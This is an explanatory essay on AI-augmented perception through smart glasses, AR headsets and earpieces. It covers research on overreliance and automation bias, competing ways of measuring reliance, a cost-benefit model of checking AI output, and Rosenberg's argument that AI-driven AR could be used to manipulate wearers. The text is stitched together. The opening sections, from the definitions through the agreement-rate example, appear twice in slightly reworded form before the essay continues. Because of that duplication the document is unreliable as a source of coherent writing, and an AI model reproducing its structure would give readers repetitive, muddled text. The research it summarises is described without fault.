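# AI-augmented perception, human judgement and trust: what research on overreliance suggests

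## What AI-augmented perception is and how reliance is measured

AI-augmented perception is the delivery of AI output to a person's eyes or ears while they look at, listen to or act in the world. The output usually reaches them through smart glasses, augmented reality (AR) headsets or earpieces. AR displays digital content over the physical scene or anchors it to the scene, such as a line on the pavement that leads to a station. Someone who types a question into a chatbot stops, reads the answer and decides what to do with it, whereas someone wearing one of these devices may get the answer as a label on the object itself, or as a voice in the ear, without stopping what they are doing.

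Few experiments have directly tested whether AI-augmented perception changes what wearers notice, believe and rely on, so the question remains open. Psychologists and computer scientists have done far more work on how often people follow a machine's advice when it is wrong. Their results may apply fully, partly or hardly at all to glasses and earpieces. Judging how far they apply requires knowing what the devices do and what the experiments measured.

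### From the scene to the wearer

In most systems, sensors capture the scene, a model interprets it, and the user receives the result as text, speech or a cue. A cue is a signal, such as an arrow or highlight, that shows the user where to look or what an object is.

*VisionClaw* (Liu, Lee and colleagues, 2026) describes how a research prototype works on Meta's Ray-Ban glasses. The camera in the glasses sends 24 frames a second to an app on the wearer's phone. To save bandwidth and cost, the app passes on only about one frame a second, compressed to half quality. It sends these frames and audio from the microphone to Gemini Live, a Google service whose model takes in images and raw audio and replies in speech. If the wearer asks for an action, such as putting a book in a shopping cart, the model passes the task to a software agent. The agent works through the web pages and returns the result,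 and the wearer hears a spoken confirmation.

Errors can enter at every step, but the wearer can't see them and hears an equally fluent sentence whatever went wrong. At one frame a second, the model may never receive an image of a bicycle that crosses the scene in half a second. Compression can blur small print, and the model can misread even a sharp picture.

Devices that attach content to places need more sensing than this. Snap's Specs, a pair of AR glasses, have two colour cameras, two infrared cameras, motion sensors and two processors, one of which handles computer vision, according to MacRumors' *Snap Launches $2,195 'Specs' Augmented Reality Glasses* (2026). A world-referenced cue stays attached to an object, or keeps pointing at it, when the wearer turns. To show one, the software has to track the head's position in the room and redraw the content as the head moves. Simpler displays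 show an arrow at a fixed spot in the lens, and the wearer has to work out what it refers to.

### What people could buy in late 2026

Many of the AI glasses on the market communicate by speech and have no display. Meta's Ray-Ban Meta glasses, which reached their third generation in September 2026, have only a camera, microphones and speakers. Google's first Gemini glasses have the same basic design. Pre-orders for the frames, which Samsung engineered, opened on 12 November (Izadi, 2026, *See our intelligent eyewear lineup and pre-order your pair*). International Business Times' *Google and Samsung Open Preorders for Gemini Smart Glasses From $395* gives 10 December as the date of general sale, in the United States and South Korea only.

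Ray-Ban Meta Audio is the closest product in this group to an AI earpiece. It has no camera, so its AI assistant has only sound and the wearer's own words to work from. Meta's *The Biggest News From Connect 2026* (2026) presents it as earbuds and an AI assistant in one light frame, and The New Indian Express' *Meta Connect 2026* (2026) gives 13 October as the date shipments start.

Glasses with a screen in the lens are also on sale. Meta Ray-Ban Display reached Canada and the UK in September and was due in France, Italy and Germany on 13 October (Meta, 2026, *New Features for Meta Ray-Ban Display*). It shows messages and directions, and Meta says its walking directions will refer to landmarks, such as a yellow house, instead of street names. Singh and Soni of Reuters point out in *Snap bets on life beyond smartphones with $2,195 Specs augmented-reality glasses* that this is still a small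 display for text and prompts. Snap's Specs can project a route onto the street itself. Snap took pre-orders from June, and GadgetBond reported early in December that the first customers' pairs were on their way (*Snap begins shipping $2,195 SPECS AR glasses*, 2026). Heavier headsets, such as Apple's Vision Pro at $3,499 and Samsung's Galaxy XR, released in 2025, offer richer AR.

Several products discussed in this area are not yet on sale. Google has demonstrated glasses with a full AR display, but Engadget's *Warby Parker seemingly spilled the beans on Google's Android XR smart glasses* found no sign that they would go on sale soon. Meta plans to sell its lightweight VR Glasses from spring 2027. Apple's first glasses, which MacRumors expects to have no display, are not due until late 2027. VisionClaw is open-source code from a research group, not a commercial product.

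### Answering, volunteering, annotating and altering

The assistant on glasses now reaching buyers mostly answers on request. Gemini gets access to the camera and microphones on the Google and Samsung glasses when the wearer calls it, according to El Español's *Samsung y Google lanzan sus primeras gafas inteligentes con Android XR* (2026). VisionClaw, an "always-on" system, streams images continuously, yet all 555 interactions that four of its authors logged in their daily lives began with the wearer speaking.

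Proactive assistance is help that a system offers without being asked. Meta calls its new AI agent, Muse, proactive and promises to bring it to Meta's glasses "in the coming months". But the uses Meta describes for the glasses start with the wearer saying the agent's name. Navigation is partly proactive, because the wearer asks once and the software then times each prompt. Research groups have already built and tested assistants that speak up without any request.

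Whether the wearer asked for help bears on reliance. A wearer who asks "is this the right platform?" knows that the matter is in doubt and can look for a sign, while one who gets an unrequested prompt may not have had a doubt. People who are used to warnings may also assume that all is well when they don't get one.

Devices also differ in how much they change the scene itself. Rosenberg (2026), in *AI-powered Augmented Reality as a Threat Vector for Human Manipulation*, separates annotating a person's view from blending content into what the person takes to be real. His chapter is an argument, not an experiment, but the distinction is useful. It rests on distal attribution, the process by which the brain assigns a sensation to something in the outside world. A hiker whose stick sinks into mud feels soft ground ahead, although the nerves that fire are in the hand and arm. A virtual object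 can become part of the wearer's picture of the surroundings by the same process, but it has to sit in the right place in three dimensions, respond to hands and real objects, and keep sight, sound and touch synchronised. Rosenberg reports from work at a US Air Force laboratory in the early 1990s that a lag of only 70 milliseconds between the senses could spoil the effect. Picture quality matters much less, just as furniture in a dark room still seems real when we see it poorly.

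A name that floats beside a stranger's head is an annotation, and the wearer can doubt it. A blend is harder to doubt because the wearer may not realise that it is virtual. In one case that Rosenberg imagines, the wearer sees a passer-by in a virtual football jersey that advertises a nearby bar.

A third possibility is to remove things from view, which engineers call diminished reality. How well this works depends on the hardware. The Vision Pro shows its wearer camera images on internal screens, whereas a person wearing Specs looks through clear lenses (The Shortcut, *Snapchat’s $2,195 AR glasses ship this fall*, 2026). Software that controls the whole image can paint over a lamp post. A see-through display adds light, so it can cover the lamp post only with something brighter. With sound, similarly, an assistant's voice is added to the street noise, while the hearing enhancement that Meta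 is adding to its glasses, for adults with mild to moderate hearing loss, changes how the street itself sounds.

### Trust, reliance and their failures

Trust is an attitude, the expectation that a system will help, and researchers usually measure it by questionnaire. Reliance is the behaviour of acting on the system's output. In *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance*, a review of 22 experiments on AI advice, Raees and Papangelis (2026) stress that trust and reliance can diverge. A person may distrust a system but use it because they have no choice. Another may report high trust in a system mainly because it tends to agree with them. So a survey in which wearers praise their glasses doesn't show whether they would follow a wrong arrow. Both trust and reliance differ from trust calibration, which is how closely a person's trust matches the system's actual reliability. High trust in a very reliable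 system is therefore well calibrated.

Automation bias is the tendency to follow automated output without adequately checking other available evidence. It produces two kinds of error:

- A commission error is acting on a wrong machine signal. The glasses label a mushroom as edible, and the wearer picks it.
- An omission error is missing something because the machine did not signal it. The glasses normally highlight approaching traffic, they fail to highlight a cyclist, and the wearer steps into the road.

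Research on AI advice uses slightly different terms. Overreliance means accepting AI output that is wrong, or delegating to AI what it cannot do well. Underreliance means rejecting output that is right. Appropriate reliance means accepting output when it is right and rejecting it when it is wrong. In a typical experiment, the AI gives an answer on every trial, so researchers can measure commission errors but not omission errors. This limits how well the results apply to glasses, where a missing cue may do as much harm as a false one.

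### Why agreement with the AI is a poor measure

An invented example shows how the rates work. A user faces 100 decisions, each with two options, and an AI recommends one option every time. The AI is right in 80 cases and wrong in 20. The user accepts 76 of the 80 right recommendations and 14 of the 20 wrong ones.

- Overreliance is 14 out of 20, or 70%.
- Underreliance is 4 out of 80, or 5%.
- The user ends up right in 76 cases by accepting and in another 6 by rejecting a wrong answer (with two options, the other one must be correct). Final accuracy is 82%.
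- The user agrees with the AI in 76 + 14 = 90 cases, or 90%.

The user accepted most of the AI's mistakes, yet the agreement rate looks harmless, perhaps even healthy for an AI that is right most of the time. Right answers outnumber wrong ones by four to one, so the rate mostly reflects how the user responded to right answers.

Two users can both agree with the AI 90% of the time but differ widely in accuracy, so the agreement rate alone cannot distinguish them. A user who accepts all 80 of the AI's right answers and 10 of its 20 wrong ones reaches a final accuracy of 90%. A user who accepts 70 of the right answers and all 20 wrong ones reaches 70%, which is worse than the AI's own 80%.

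Final accuracy is more informative, but it also depends on how accurate the AI is. Suppose the user in the example gets a better AI, right in 95 cases out of 100, and keeps the same habits of 5% underreliance and 70% overreliance. Agreement rises to about 94%. Final accuracy is about 92%, three points below the AI's own accuracy, because the user now overrules more right answers than wrong ones. With the weaker AI, the same habits made the user two points more accurate than the AI. I would not call either agreement or final accuracy a measure of the user's judgement, so studies need to report both error rates along with the AI's own accuracy.

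## What AI-augmented perception is and how reliance is measured

AI-augmented perception delivers AI output to people's eyes or ears while they look at, listen to or act in the world. The output usually comes through smart glasses, augmented reality (AR) headsets or earpieces. AR displays digital content over the physical scene or anchors it there, such as a line on the pavement that leads to a station. People wearing these devices may see an answer as a label on the object itself, or hear it, without stopping what they are doing, whereas someone who types a question into a chatbot stops, reads the answer and decides what to do with it.

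We don't yet know whether this changes what people notice, believe and rely on, and few experiments have tested it directly with wearers. Psychologists and computer scientists have done far more work on the related question of how often people follow a machine's advice when it is wrong. How far their results apply to glasses and earpieces is uncertain, and depends on what the devices do and what the experiments measured.

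### From the scene to the wearer

In most systems, sensors capture the scene, a model interprets it, and the user receives the result as text, speech or a cue. A cue is a signal, such as an arrow or highlight, that shows the user where to look or what an object is.

*VisionClaw* (Liu, Lee and colleagues, 2026) describes a research prototype that runs on Meta's Ray-Ban glasses. The camera in the glasses sends 24 frames a second to an app on the wearer's phone. To save bandwidth and cost, the app passes on only about one frame a second, compressed to half quality. It sends these frames and the microphone's audio to Gemini Live, a Google service whose model takes in images and raw audio and replies in speech. If the wearer asks for an action, such as putting a book in a shopping cart, the model passes the task to a software agent. The agent works through the web pages and returns the result,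 and the wearer hears a spoken confirmation.

Errors can occur at every step, and the wearer doesn't see them happen. At one frame a second, a bicycle that crosses the scene in half a second may never reach the model. Compression can blur small print, and the model can misread even a sharp picture. After any of these errors, the wearer may hear a sentence as fluent as if nothing had gone wrong.

Devices that attach content to places need more sensing than this. According to MacRumors' *Snap Launches $2,195 'Specs' Augmented Reality Glasses* (2026), Snap's Specs, a pair of AR glasses, have two colour cameras, two infrared cameras, motion sensors and two processors, one of which handles computer vision. A world-referenced cue stays attached to an object, or keeps pointing at it, when the wearer turns. To show one, the software has to track the head's position in the room and redraw the content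 as the head moves. Simpler displays show an arrow at a fixed spot in the lens, and the wearer has to work out what it refers to.

### What people could buy in late 2026

Many AI glasses talk to the wearer and have no display. Meta's Ray-Ban Meta glasses, which reached their third generation in September 2026, work this way, with a camera, microphones and speakers. Google's first Gemini glasses work the same way. Google's *See our intelligent eyewear lineup and pre-order your pair* (Izadi, 2026) announced pre-orders on 12 November for frames that Samsung engineered. They go on general sale in the United States and South Korea on 10 December, according to International Business Times' *Google and Samsung Open Preorders for Gemini Smart Glasses From $395*.

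Ray-Ban Meta Audio is the product in this group most similar to an AI earpiece, and it also has no camera. Meta's *The Biggest News From Connect 2026* (2026) describes it as earbuds and an AI assistant in one light frame, and The New Indian Express' *Meta Connect 2026* (2026) gives 13 October as the date shipments start. Without a camera, the assistant can use little more than sound and the wearer's words.

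Meta also sells glasses with a screen in the lens. According to Meta's *New Features for Meta Ray-Ban Display* (2026), Meta Ray-Ban Display, already on sale in the United States, reached Canada and the UK in September, with France, Italy and Germany to follow on 13 October. The glasses show directions, and Meta says its walking directions will refer to landmarks, telling the wearer to turn left at the yellow house instead of at Third Street. In *Snap bets on life beyond smartphones with $2,195 Specs augmented-reality glasses*, Reuters reporters Singh and Soni point out that this is still a small display for text and prompts. Snap's Specs can project a route onto the street itself. Snap took pre-orders from June, and GadgetBond's *Snap begins shipping $2,195 SPECS AR glasses* (2026) reported in early December that shipping had begun. Heavier headsets also offer AR, including Apple's Vision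 Pro, at $3,499, and Samsung's Galaxy XR, released in 2025.

Other devices are not yet in shops. Google has demonstrated glasses with a full AR display, but it was unclear whether they would arrive soon, according to Engadget's *Warby Parker seemingly spilled the beans on Google's Android XR smart glasses*. Meta plans to start selling its lightweight VR Glasses in spring 2027. MacRumors expects Apple's first glasses, which will have no display, in late 2027. VisionClaw is open-source code from a group of researchers, not a consumer product.

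### Answering, volunteering, annotating and altering

The assistant on glasses now reaching buyers mostly answers on request. Gemini gets access to the camera and microphones on the Google and Samsung glasses when the wearer calls it, according to El Español's *Samsung y Google lanzan sus primeras gafas inteligentes con Android XR* (2026). Even an "always-on" assistant can rely on the wearer to start an interaction. VisionClaw streams images continuously, yet all 555 interactions that four of its authors logged in their daily lives began with the wearer speaking.

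Proactive assistance is help that a system offers without being asked. Meta calls its new AI agent, Muse, proactive and promises to bring it to the company's glasses "in the coming months". However, in the use Meta describes for the glasses, the wearer first says the agent's name. Navigation is partly proactive, because the wearer asks once and the software then chooses when to give each prompt. Research groups have already built and tested assistants that speak up on their own.

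Whether wearers ask for information or receive it unrequested matters for reliance. A wearer who asks "Is this the right platform?" knows they are unsure and can look for a sign, while one who gets an unrequested prompt may not have been in doubt. People who are used to warnings may also take the absence of one to mean that all is well.

Devices also differ in how much they alter the scene a person perceives. Rosenberg (2026), in *AI-powered Augmented Reality as a Threat Vector for Human Manipulation*, distinguishes annotating a person's view from blending content into what the person takes to be real. The chapter is an argument, not an experiment, but the distinction is useful. It rests on what psychologists call distal attribution, the process by which the brain assigns a sensation to something in the outside world. A hiker whose stick sinks into mud feels soft ground ahead, although the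 nerves that fire are in the hiker's muscles. By the same process, a virtual object can seem part of the wearer's surroundings if it stays in the right place in three dimensions, responds to hands and real objects, and keeps sight, sound and touch in sync. Rosenberg reports from work at a US Air Force laboratory in the early 1990s that a lag of only 70 milliseconds between the senses could spoil the effect. Picture quality matters much less, just as real furniture in a dark room is hard to see clearly but still seems real.

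A name that floats beside a stranger's head is an annotation. One of Rosenberg's imagined cases is a blend, in which the wearer sees a virtual advertisement for a nearby bar on a passer-by's team jersey. People can doubt a floating label, but they may not realise that there is anything to doubt about the jersey.

Software can also remove things from view, which engineers call diminished reality. How well it does this depends heavily on the hardware. The Shortcut's *Snapchat’s $2,195 AR glasses ship this fall* (2026) explains that the Vision Pro shows camera images on internal screens, while people wearing Specs look through clear lenses. Software that controls the whole image can paint over a lamp post, but a see-through display generally only adds light, so it has to draw something brighter on top. Sound can also be added or altered. An assistant's voice plays over the street noise, while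 the hearing enhancement that Meta is adding to its glasses, for adults with perceived mild to moderate hearing loss, changes how the street itself sounds.

### Trust, reliance and their failures

Trust is an attitude, the expectation that a system will help, and researchers usually measure it by questionnaire. Reliance is a behaviour, acting on the system's output. In *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance*, a review of 22 studies of AI advice, Raees and Papangelis (2026) stress that one can occur without the other. A person may distrust a system but have no choice but to use it. Another may report high trust in a system because its answers match their own. So a survey in which wearers praise their glasses doesn't show whether they would follow a wrong arrow. Trust calibration is a separate concept, the match between a person's trust and the system's actual reliability, so high trust in a very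 reliable system is well calibrated.

Automation bias is the tendency to follow automated output without adequately checking other available evidence. It can lead to two kinds of error:

- A commission error is acting on a wrong machine signal. The glasses label a mushroom as edible, and the wearer picks it.
- An omission error is missing something because the machine did not signal it. The glasses normally highlight approaching traffic, they fail to highlight a cyclist, and the wearer steps into the road.

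(A cue can also hold attention so firmly that the wearer misses other events, an effect called attentional tunnelling.)

Research on AI advice uses slightly different terms. Overreliance means accepting AI output that is wrong, or delegating tasks that AI cannot do well. Underreliance means rejecting output that is right. Appropriate reliance means accepting output when it is right and rejecting it when it is wrong. In a typical experiment, the AI gives an answer on every trial, so the experiment can measure commission errors but not omission errors. This limits how well the results apply to glasses, where a missing cue may do as much harm as a false one.

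### Why agreement with the AI is a poor measure

An invented example shows how the rates work. A user makes 100 decisions, each between two options, and an AI recommends one option every time. The AI is right in 80 cases and wrong in 20. The user accepts 76 of the 80 right recommendations and 14 of the 20 wrong ones.

- Overreliance is 14 out of 20, or 70%.
- Underreliance is 4 out of 80, or 5%.
- The user ends up right in 76 cases by accepting and in another 6 by rejecting a wrong answer (with two options, the other one must be correct). Final accuracy is 82%.
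- The user agrees with the AI in 76 + 14 = 90 cases, or 90%.

The user accepted most of the AI's mistakes, but the agreement rate still looks harmless. The AI's right answers outnumber its wrong ones by four to one, so the rate mostly reflects how the user responded to the right answers.

Two users can agree with an AI equally often but differ in accuracy, so an experimenter who records only agreement cannot tell them apart. Suppose an AI gets 80 of 100 answers right, and two users each accept 90 of its answers. One accepts all 80 right answers and 10 wrong ones, corrects the other 10, and reaches 90% accuracy. The other accepts 70 right answers and all 20 wrong ones, and reaches only 70%, which is worse than the AI alone.

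Final accuracy is more informative, but it also depends on how accurate the AI is. If the user in the example gets a better AI, right in 95 cases out of 100, and keeps the same habits (5% underreliance and 70% overreliance), agreement rises to about 94%. Final accuracy is about 92%, three points below the AI's own accuracy, because the user now overrules more right answers than wrong ones. With the weaker AI, the same habits made the user two points more accurate than the AI.

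### One behaviour, several names

Researchers do not agree on what counts as overreliance either. Raees and Papangelis group their 22 studies under three views. Ten studies take the "traditional" view and compare the AI's advice with the person's final decision, as in the example above. Another ten take the "appropriateness" view, which Max Schemmer and colleagues introduced in 2023. These studies also consider what the person decided before seeing the advice, and count only the cases in which either that initial decision or the AI's advice was right, but not both. The other two studies take the "dominance" view of Federico Cabitza and colleagues and assess whether the technology's influence helped or harmed.

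Suppose the user in the example had first decided alone and had been right in 68 of the 100 cases. The cases might then split as follows, with each group labelled according to each view.

| First decision | AI advice | Final decision | Cases | Traditional | Appropriateness | Dominance |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong | Wrong | Wrong | 8 | Overreliance | Not counted | Detrimental reliance |
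| Wrong | Right | Wrong | 4 | Underreliance | Incorrect self-reliance | Detrimental self-reliance |
| Wrong | Right | Right | 20 | Appropriate reliance | Correct AI reliance | Beneficial over-reliance |
| Right | Wrong | Wrong | 6 | Overreliance | Incorrect AI reliance | Detrimental over-reliance |
| Right | Wrong | Right | 6 | Appropriate reliance | Correct self-reliance | Beneficial self-reliance |
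| Right | Right | Right | 56 | Appropriate reliance | Not counted | Beneficial reliance |

On the traditional view, overreliance occurred in 14 of 20 cases, the 70% given earlier. The appropriateness view excludes 8 of those 14 because the user had made the same mistake alone and the AI may have had no influence. That leaves 12 cases in which the user began right and the AI was wrong, and the user gave way in 6 of them, or 50%. The review's appendix uses another formula: right first decisions that the person changed to wrong ones because of the advice, divided by all cases of initial disagreement. There are 36 initial disagreements here, so the rate is 6 out of 36, or 17%. The same 100 decisions thus yield 70%, 50% or 17%, so comparing two studies by their headline rates can be badly misleading. The dominance view can also mislead, because it counts the 20 cases in which good advice corrected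 a mistake as "over-reliance".

The traditional rate measures how often people fail to catch the AI's errors, whatever the cause. The rate based on first decisions comes closer to measuring whether the AI changed anyone's mind. Neither measure appears in every study, even though Raees and Papangelis had already excluded studies that measured only accuracy, agreement or switching. Thirteen of the 22 studies report overreliance and eight report underreliance, so the literature offers more evidence about people who follow AI too much than about people who follow it too little.

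Reliance measures that require an initial decision without advice are hard to apply to AI-augmented perception. In 20 of the 22 studies, people made a decision, saw the advice, then decided again. A highlight in a lens appears at the same time as the scene, so there is no earlier judgement to record. Experimenters can instead compare trials with and without the cue, but this shows only the cue's average effect, not which decisions it changed.

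The samples and tasks also differ from everyday use of a wearable. Twenty of the studies recruited lay people or crowd workers for tasks such as judging hotel reviews, loan applications or photographs of birds, and seven simulated the AI. Most measured reliance separately for each interaction, and few tracked how it changed as people gained experience with a system. Samsung says its glasses last up to nine hours on one charge, so a wearer could have more exchanges with the assistant in a week than many participants had in a whole experiment.

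## Why information given to the senses might be trusted differently

How far the screen experiments apply to glasses and earpieces depends partly on why people follow a machine when it is wrong. Psychologists have attributed this to saved effort, misplaced trust and divided attention.

### Why people follow a wrong machine

The effort explanation, which comes from aviation, is that people spend as little thought on a decision as they can, and a machine's signal lets them stop looking early. In a 1998 study of pilots, Mosier and colleagues described automation bias as the use of automated cues as a shortcut in place of a careful search for information. Jovchevski, Buijsman and Neerincx (2026), in *What is Wrong With Automation Bias?*, recount an earlier simulator experiment in which an automated checklist wrongly advised pilots to shut down an engine that was not on fire. Other cockpit instruments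 contradicted the advice, but 75% of the pilots followed it, compared with 25% who made the same mistake with a traditional checklist.

Other researchers emphasize misplaced trust more. Dzindolet and colleagues, whose work Jovchevski and colleagues also discuss, found that most participants expected an automated aid to do much better than a human one. When the experimenters explained why the aid might err, participants trusted it more, even though they knew it had made twice as many errors as they had. But people who are inclined to trust automation can still monitor it well. *Trust in automation* (Lee and See, 2004) describes a study in which people who scored high on a complacency questionnaire caught 53.4% of the automation's failures when its reliability stayed constant, while low scorers caught only 18.7%.

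Which of these explanations fits may depend on how hard the evidence is to reach. Participants in early experiments by Skitka and colleagues had all the relevant data close at hand, and those who believed computers were superior were much more likely to follow advice that the data contradicted. The researchers argued that effort and vigilance matter far more when information is harder to get. If so, a wearer who follows a wrong arrow past a door in plain view probably trusts the glasses too much, while one who accepts a wrong platform number may just not want to walk to the departure board to check.

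The attention explanation is based on workload. In *Complacency and bias in human use of automation*, Parasuraman and Manzey (2010) reviewed studies of automation bias and of complacency, in which people supervising a system detect its failures less well than people doing the task by hand. They found that complacency occurs when other tasks compete with the automated one for a person's attention. A cyclist who gets directions through an earpiece has competing tasks for the whole journey. But divided attention can't explain every case, because Lyell and Coiera found automation bias in people with only one task, such as reading heart traces. Parasuraman and Manzey also linked both complacency and bias to excessive trust, so the three explanations overlap.

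### Failing to look and looking but deferring

Jovchevski and colleagues divide automation bias by how people treat evidence that contradicts the machine. In the weak form, people never consult that evidence, while in the strong form they consult it and follow the machine anyway. The authors call this epistemic deference, which means treating another agent's judgement as more credible than one's own only because it comes from that agent.

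Their main example of the strong form is an experiment by Rosbach and colleagues, in which 28 pathologists estimated the percentage of tumour cells in images with and without AI. In 67 of 560 AI-assisted estimates, the pathologists gave up their own assessment for the AI's. This improved the estimate in 29 cases and replaced a correct assessment with an error in the other 38, or 7% of assisted estimates. Time pressure made these errors larger but not more frequent.

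One can object that an unsure expert is sensible to defer to a good system. Jovchevski and colleagues reply that trust should depend on whether the system deserves it, however unsure the person feels. That seems right in principle, but a split of 38 to 29 is weak evidence that the pathologists trusted the AI too much. A trust game run by Klingbeil and colleagues is better evidence of deference. Players first judged from a partner's record whether the partner would cooperate. Among those who thought cooperation very unlikely, 6% cooperated without advice, and 44% cooperated when advice labelled as coming from an AI encouraged them to. Advice labelled as coming from an expert had no significant effect.

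People wearing glasses often won't have formed a judgement before the output arrives, so I expect the weak form to be more common in everyday use.

Their trust also has to vary correctly between functions and over time. Functional specificity is Lee and See's term for how well a person's trust distinguishes between a system's functions, and temporal specificity is their term for how well it follows moment-to-moment changes in the system's abilities. An assistant on glasses may read signs well, identify plants badly and get worse at both after dark, but the wearer hears the same voice throughout. According to Lee and See, people can base their trust on how a system has performed, how it works and what its designers built it for. Wearers rarely know much about how the assistant works, and they learn about its performance only from errors they notice.

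### When checking is worth the trouble

A simple rule shows when a person should check a machine's output. Checking pays when

(chance the output is wrong) × (loss if it is wrong) × (chance that checking catches the error) > cost of checking.

Suppose a traveller asks for a platform number. A wrong answer means a missed train and a wait of 30 minutes, or 1,800 seconds. The answer is wrong 5% of the time, and a 20-second walk to the departure board would catch 90% of errors. Checking would save an expected 0.05 × 1,800 × 0.9 = 81 seconds, which is more than the 20 seconds it takes. The numbers in this table are all invented, and each of the other rows changes one term.

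| Situation | Chance wrong, as the traveller sees it | Loss if wrong | Chance of catching the error | Expected gain | Cost of checking |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Departure board nearby | 5% | 1,800 s | 90% | 81 s | 20 s |
| Many earlier answers seemed right | 0.5% | 1,800 s | 90% | 8 s | 20 s |
| Minor matter, such as the best exit | 5% | 60 s | 90% | 3 s | 20 s |
| No board and no source, so the traveller can only ask again | 5% | 1,800 s | 20% | 18 s | 20 s |
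| Train about to leave | 5% | 1,800 s | 90% | 81 s | 200 s |

(In the last row, the walk adds a 10% chance of missing the train even if the answer was right, which costs another 180 seconds on average.)

When output is frequent, a long run of apparently good answers lowers the error rate that the wearer expects, and little is at stake in most of what an always-on assistant tells people. Fast output makes checking harder, because the wearer has to interrupt something, and it may leave time only for a glance, which is less likely to reveal an error. Output without a source makes checking less likely to work.

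Only the traveller in the second row is making a mistake. The real error rate is still 5%, so skipping the check loses them 61 seconds on average. In the last three rows, a traveller with perfectly calibrated trust would skip it too. Yet an experimenter using the traditional measure would record overreliance every time one of these travellers accepted a wrong answer. A high rate of overreliance on this measure would therefore not prove that wearers were biased.

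*Delegation and Verification under AI* (Huang, Xiao and Vishnoi, 2026) reaches a similar result for the workplace. In its mathematical model, even unbiased workers can delegate more and check less than their institution would want, because they weigh only what they themselves stand to gain or lose. Similarly, a cyclist deciding whether to check a prompt may not consider that following a wrong one could injure a pedestrian.

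In *Counting the Bandages*, Lijo (2026) calculates how much time a wrong belief about an AI's error rate can waste. In his model, the chance that an error remains unfound falls exponentially with checking time. Checking is worthwhile only if the error rate is above κ/(c − R), where κ is the average time needed to find an error that is there, c is the time lost later if it is missed, and R is the time needed to repair it if the person finds it. This is the simple rule applied to the first moment of checking. With κ at 5 minutes, c at 600 and R at 10, the threshold is about 0.85%. A worker who believes the AI errs ten times less often than it does can appear to save about 12 minutes a task but lose 33.5 once the missed errors take effect. A worker who overestimates the error rate by the same factor loses only about 7 minutes.

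Lijo's own test used AI reviewers to check briefs that each contained nine figures. A reviewer given an error rate ten times too low skipped seven more figures per brief than one given the true rate. It missed a wrong figure in 22.5% of the briefs, while the correctly informed reviewer missed none. This result agrees with the model but doesn't show how people behave.

There is better evidence that people weigh effort against reward. In *Explanations Can Reduce Overreliance on AI Systems During Decision-Making*, Vasconcelos, Jörke and colleagues (2022) ran five studies in which 731 participants looked for the exit of a maze with help from a simulated AI. Participants followed wrong advice less often when the AI's explanation was easier to check and when a correct answer earned more money. However, they were solving puzzles on a screen and knew they had a problem to solve. Someone who hears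 an unrequested remark while crossing a road may not weigh effort against reward at all.

Wearers may also struggle to learn the error rate. *Modeling AI Overreliance as a Complex Adaptive System* (2026) is a simulation built on the assumption that users learn the truth about an AI only when they verify its output, while unchecked use leaves them with a vaguer and more favourable impression. That is plausible for plant names and translations, but a traveller sent to the wrong platform will soon discover the error without checking. Learning by checking is also slow. In the station example, checking is no longer worthwhile once the error rate drops below about 1.2%. By the formula Lijo uses, a traveller would need about 240 checked answers, all of them correct, to be 95% confident that the rate was that low, and the result would hold only for platform numbers.

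### The case for extra influence

Many people worry that the same wrong information will have more effect through glasses or an earpiece than on a phone. The argument depends on these premises:

- The output arrives without a request, so the wearer has no question in mind and no particular doubt.
- The wearer can't see where it came from.
- It fits the scene, so the wearer treats it as part of the surroundings.
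- The wearer has to act before there is time to check.

Each premise is true of some devices and false of others. Most assistants on sale wait for a question, so unrequested output is mainly found in navigation and research prototypes. People could also get used to ignoring it. A spoken answer usually comes without a source, but so do many chatbot answers on a phone, and a display in the lens could show the source. Time is short for a cyclist at a junction but not for a museum visitor. The pathologists' results also suggest that time pressure may make deference more harmful without making people defer more often.

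The premise most specific to AI-augmented perception, and the one Rosenberg develops, is that the added information fits the scene. He argues from distal attribution, the process that lets a hiker feel soft ground through a stick. His account also explains when this process fails. A film projected on a wall may show people in a room, but nobody thinks the room continues behind the wall. A virtual book that sinks into a real desk looks wrong because what the eye sees no longer matches what the hand does. Virtual shadows, matching room acoustics and a small jolt at the moment of contact help a virtual object seem real.

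Rosenberg also describes sitting in a car wash, where he often feels the car roll forward even though he knows that it is parked and the rollers are moving. By analogy, knowing about a headset wouldn't stop virtual objects from seeming real. But the example also shows the gap in the argument, because Rosenberg feels the car move without believing that it is moving. An object can look completely real to people who know that it isn't, so distal attribution alone doesn't determine what they will believe. It might still affect what they do, just as a driver in a car wash may reach for the brake.

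### Rosenberg's argument about manipulation

Rosenberg's larger worry is that companies or governments could use AI-driven AR to manipulate people. He compares the process to a thermostat, which measures a room's temperature and adjusts the heating until the room reaches a target. Here the target is what a sponsor wants the wearer to do or believe. The system tries to influence the wearer, detects the reaction through cameras, microphones and other sensors, adjusts its tactics and tries again.

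In Rosenberg's main example, a person considering buying a car sits in a coffeehouse wearing AR glasses. While the person looks away, the system adds a virtual couple at a nearby table. The couple chat, and once the wearer's face or pupils show interest, they start praising a car they have just bought. If the wearer seems interested when they mention the engine, they talk more about performance. The wearer believes this is an overheard conversation and doesn't know it is a sales pitch. Rosenberg also imagines software that hides a homeless encampment behind a virtual construction fence.

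The coffeehouse example combines two independent dangers. The first is that the wearer mistakes the couple for real people. This requires convincing blended AR, which Rosenberg credits to the Apple Vision Pro and the Meta Quest 3, headsets that few people would wear in a café. He says today's smart glasses only annotate the view. The second danger is the feedback loop, which doesn't need realistic images. It could work through a friendly voice in an earpiece or, with fewer sensors, through a chatbot on a phone. Wearables add continuous observation and the chance to speak to the wearer when they are standing outside the shop.

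Rosenberg offers no experiment in which such a loop changed anyone's beliefs or purchases. He assumes that a system can reliably read interest from a face or a pupil, and that adapting to it persuades people better than a good fixed message. He also expects people to defer blindly to assistants they regard as cleverer than themselves, which is a larger-scale version of what Jovchevski and colleagues call epistemic deference. Among other remedies, he proposes making virtual advertisements glow or shimmer. This would turn a blend back into an annotation, which the wearer can at least recognise as coming from the device.

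### Reasons to expect less influence

One objection to the idea that people might trust such information differently is that wearers know they have a device on. This objection is strong when the output is a spoken sentence or a floating label, because wearers then know which part of the scene came from the device. When virtual content blends convincingly with the real scene, they may know only that something in view could be virtual.

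Visible errors should also reduce trust. Jovchevski and colleagues point to research on algorithm aversion, in which people who had seen an algorithm err rejected its advice even though it outperformed human judgement. A wearer would easily notice a label that drifts off its object or identifies their own spaniel as a poodle, so sensory delivery could even lead to underreliance. But people need the glasses most for unfamiliar things, where mistakes are harder to notice.

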